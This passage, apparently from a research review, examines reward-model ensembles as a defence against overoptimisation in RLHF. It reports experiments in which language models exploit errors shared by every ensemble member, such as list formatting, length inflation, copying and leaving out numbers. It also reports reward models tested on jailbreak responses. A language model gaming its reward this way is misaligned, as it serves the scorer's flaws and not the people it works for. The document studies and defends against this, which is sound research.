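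The cautious rules also depend on the scale of the rewards and on constant shifts. If every reward in the table doubles, the variance quadruples, and the variance penalty chooses B instead of C. Subtracting 6 from all three of the third member's rewards would change none of its Bradley-Terry predictions, but the minimum and the variance penalty would then choose A, as the mean already does. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent such shifts by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

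### What more members cannot remove

Suppose each of n members has an error with variance s, and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n variances, each equal to s, and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to r·s. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean error:

(n·s + n(n − 1)·r·s)/n² = r·s + (1 − r)·s/n.

Adding members shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. The next table continues the best-of-16 example with s = 1 and selection by the members' mean score. Disagreement is the expected value of V.

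| Correlation r | Error variance, 5 members | Disagreement, 5 members | Quality chosen, 5 members | Quality chosen, unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.27 | 1.28 |

A single member achieves 1.25, so averaging five highly correlated members barely helps. These members also disagree least, although their mean is the least reliable in the table. Low disagreement is therefore reassuring only if there is some other reason to think the members' errors are independent.

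Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the same formula as an effective number of members, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which cannot exceed 1/r. They estimated it at about 1.5 for a panel of four reward models. With equal variances, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, so adding more similar models could not raise the effective number above 1.8. The true effective number may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another reward model, and any noise in that model looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

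Monteiro Paes and colleagues extend this to training. If the members' errors are unbiased, then as members are added, a language model trained on the ensemble approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward. But the language model continues to exploit any errors the members share.

### Cautious rules with a simulated judge

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. They used a reward model with seven billion parameters as the "gold" judge, because human judgements of every optimised response would have been expensive. This model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and they trained much smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on these labels. Each ensemble had five members with the same data and settings but different fine-tuning seeds, which changed the starting weights of the final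 layer and the order of the data. In half the experiments they flipped 25% of the labels, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree.

Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Without label noise, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) ended with gold scores about 30% above that of the average single reward model, and none overoptimised. With noise, the gain was about 75%, but only the mean overoptimised. Rewards have no natural zero, so these percentages are less informative than the shapes of the curves.

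Overoptimisation was harder to stop in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which kept the language model so close to its starting point that it lost much of the possible improvement. An ensemble of four or five reward models was enough, and the fifth added little.

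Disagreement between members helps explain these results. When Coste and colleagues trained the language model on the members' mean reward with noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold, so the language model had moved towards responses that only some members rated highly. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

### Pretraining seeds, and errors that every member shares

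Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained 25 reward models for each task and size, and from these built ensembles of five whose members differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. They scored the results with a much larger reward model.

In the tests with the largest reward models, the summary of a Reddit post with the highest reward was chosen from 64 candidates. The judge preferred it to a summary from the unoptimised language model 90.0% of the time when the reward was the mean over an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when it was the mean over an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% when it came from a single reward model. For a chatbot's replies, chosen from 32 candidates, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%.

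The differences were much larger when they trained the chatbot with reinforcement learning against their smallest reward models. The table gives the judge's average score, with the mean as the combination rule:

| KL penalty weight λ | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

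Ensembles make little difference under a strong penalty. As the penalty weakens, the single reward model fails first, then the fine-tuning ensemble. The pretraining ensemble holds up best, but its score also falls between the last two rows. Using different pretraining seeds therefore delays overoptimisation but does not rule it out.

The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less than the choice of members. For the 64 summaries, taking the minimum over the pretraining ensemble gave 88.3%, slightly worse than the mean. Cautious rules such as the minimum did slightly better than the mean only for the smaller reward models on summaries, where errors specific to one member were probably larger. Such errors may also explain why cautious rules helped most in Coste and colleagues' experiments when the labels were noisy.

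Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors that no rule could catch. During training for helpfulness, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its members, although only about 8% of replies in the preference data had that format. When the reward was based on human preferences, summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. When it was based on factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely. Every member rewarded these patterns. They argue this happens because the preference data contain little information about such extreme texts, and all the members extrapolate in the same direction.

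Eisenstein and colleagues may also have missed some failures, because they trained the judge on the same preferences as the ensemble. When they instead used a separate language model that was not trained on those data, they found more cases in which further optimisation made the responses worse.

### How much a search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab turn the correlation formula into a guarantee for best-of-K search. Let q be a response's quality and z the ensemble's mean error on it. The chosen response has the highest q + z, so its quality can fall short of the best candidate's only by as much as its error exceeds the best candidate's. The shortfall is therefore at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the K candidates. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance v, the expected shortfall is at most

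2√(2v log K).

The bound grows slowly with K, rising by only 41% when the number of candidates goes from 16 to 256. But a large ensemble of correlated members does not lower it by much. With r = 0.5, even an unlimited number of members only halves v, which lowers the bound by the same factor as going from 256 candidates back to 16.

The guarantee also holds for a search that uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, provided the errors stay equally well behaved given everything already tried. Reinforcement learning can easily break this condition, because the language model moves towards regions where it has found high rewards.

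Afrin and Shihab also prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Adding any amount h to a response's true quality and subtracting h from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Estimating the shared error therefore requires outside evidence of quality, which is hard to find for open-ended tasks. When they used two reward models from different families as outside judges, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

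In a test with verifiable answers, five reward models chose among 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote the solutions, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct solution.

| Rule | Correct solutions chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Variance penalty | 13 |

Averaging all five reward models beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the other rules for combining the models differed from the mean by more than chance could explain. The mean still missed 32 of the 44 problems it could have got right, and more cautious rules barely changed that.

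### Cheaper ensembles

The usual way to save compute is to train several small reward heads on top of one pretrained language model. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a version that also penalises each head for moving far from its random starting weights. The penalty keeps the heads diverse, but by design part of their disagreement then comes from the starting weights. Because the heads share all their features, they cannot show the kind of disagreement that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

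The merged reward model of Fu and Xue takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. When they trained a language model against it, a larger judge model generally scored the results higher than when they trained against ensembles of four reward models, under all three rules, or against a weight-averaged model. The judge's score still fell after its peak. With six active experts, the unmerged version reached a lower maximum score but generally kept improving to the end of training, so merging made the reward model faster but somewhat less resistant to overoptimisation.

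### Remedies that use a single reward model

Dai and colleagues kept the language model from producing text that the reward model cannot score reliably. During reinforcement learning, they assigned the lowest possible value to any token that the reward model's training data did not support and left the values of supported tokens unchanged. In their tests, the true reward kept rising with this method, while language models trained against ensembles of four reward models still overoptimised, whether the ensemble used the minimum score or a variance penalty.

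In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used a training algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For each response, they computed the smallest change in the reward model's final layer that would move that response's reward to the other side of the average, and they gave less weight to responses that needed only a small change. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's response to a human-written one.

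| Task and language model | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble of three, variance penalty | Method of Dai and colleagues | Method of Ono and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
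| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model in all four summarisation settings and better in both instruction settings. The comparison puts ensembles at a disadvantage, because the three members were smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size similar. In the first setting, however, larger members did not help. Several figures also come from a single run. The method of Dai and colleagues did much worse here than in their own experiments, which is a reason for caution about any remedy that only its inventors have tested. The method of Ono and colleagues still needed a KL penalty, and it also collapsed when the penalty was very small.

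A third approach is to train the reward model on inputs designed to fool it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that language models trained against such reward models drifted less from their starting point and won more comparisons. One of these reward models had a worse held-out loss than the ordinary reward model but still produced better language models, so held-out loss does not reliably predict how a reward model behaves under optimisation.

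According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), training a language model more conservatively on fixed data can make it exploit reward errors more during later reinforcement learning.

### What the disagreement can expose

An ensemble's disagreement reflects only what differed between its members' training runs.

| What differs between members | What their disagreement can expose | What they still share |
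|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed, as in Coste and colleagues | Rewards that depend on the final layer's starting weights or the order of the data | Pretrained features, preference data, permitted answers |
| Random resamples of the data, as in *Pessimism's Paradox* | Rewards that depend on which comparisons happened to be in the sample | Pretrained features, source of the data, permitted answers |
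| Pretraining seed, as in Eisenstein and colleagues | Rewards that depend on the features learned in pretraining | Type of pretraining text, preference data, permitted answers |

The last entry is the same for all three kinds of ensemble. If the judges could only answer "A" or "B", no choice of seeds or samples will show that they sometimes wanted to answer "incomparable". For a linear Bradley-Terry model with a unique best fit, different starts do not even reveal a lack of data.

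### Agreement on a reward that hides a conflict

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the effects of hidden context. This is anything that affects the judges' answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the objective the judge had in mind.

One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on college applications and learns from users' preferences. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and would be 1 unit better off without information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The other 20% would be 10 units better off with it. On average, including the information is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But users prefer the response without it in 80% of comparisons, so the best Bradley-Terry fit scores the response with it lower by log 4, or 1.39.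 With enough data, every member of an ensemble reaches this same gap from any starting point. Because the members agree, a chatbot optimised against their mean, their minimum or their mean with a variance penalty will leave the information out.

With more than two options, the fit ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. If every pair appears equally often and each option has its own utility, setting the slope of the loss to zero makes each option's average predicted win rate equal to its observed one. Options with higher utilities have higher predicted win rates, so the ranking by utility matches the ranking by Borda count. The small penalty on large utilities that Siththaranjan and colleagues add does not change this ranking. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such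 comparisons, even with unlimited data.

The driver's routes raise the same problem. A two-answer fit learns only total utility, so it gives a difference of zero both to two identical routes and to two routes whose utilities differ by (8, −8). Every member of an ensemble will give both pairs this same difference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show the practical effect with a public dataset in which half the comparisons favour helpfulness and half favour harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers) and counted how often the harmful response scored higher.

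| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model predicts a range of possible utilities for each response instead of a single number. Its cautious score is the first percentile of that range, which is low when a response is good by one standard and bad by the other. Unlike an ensemble's disagreement, this spread does not disappear with more data. The model also does not need a record of which objective each judge used.

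However, the spread makes the model harder to fit. One version gives each response's utility a normal distribution with a learned mean and standard deviation. If the judge prefers the response with the higher mean, the loss rises from 0 towards log 2 as the standard deviations grow. A convex loss cannot rise and then level off, so representing the conflict this way also removes the guarantee of a single optimum.

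Most evidence on ensembles under optimisation comes from two-answer data. Coste and colleagues' gold judge also gave each response a single score, so their simulated preferences could not contain a lasting conflict between objectives. None of these experiments optimised against an ensemble of four-answer models such as MOBT.

The disagreement found in such an ensemble would depend on which quantity is compared across its members. In the earlier three-pair example, the good fit and the poor one both give every pair a total utility difference of zero, so comparing only total utility would show no disagreement. Comparing predicted answers would show that the fits differ, because for the pair that the driver called a tie, one gives "incomparable" a probability of 17% and the other gives it 63%.
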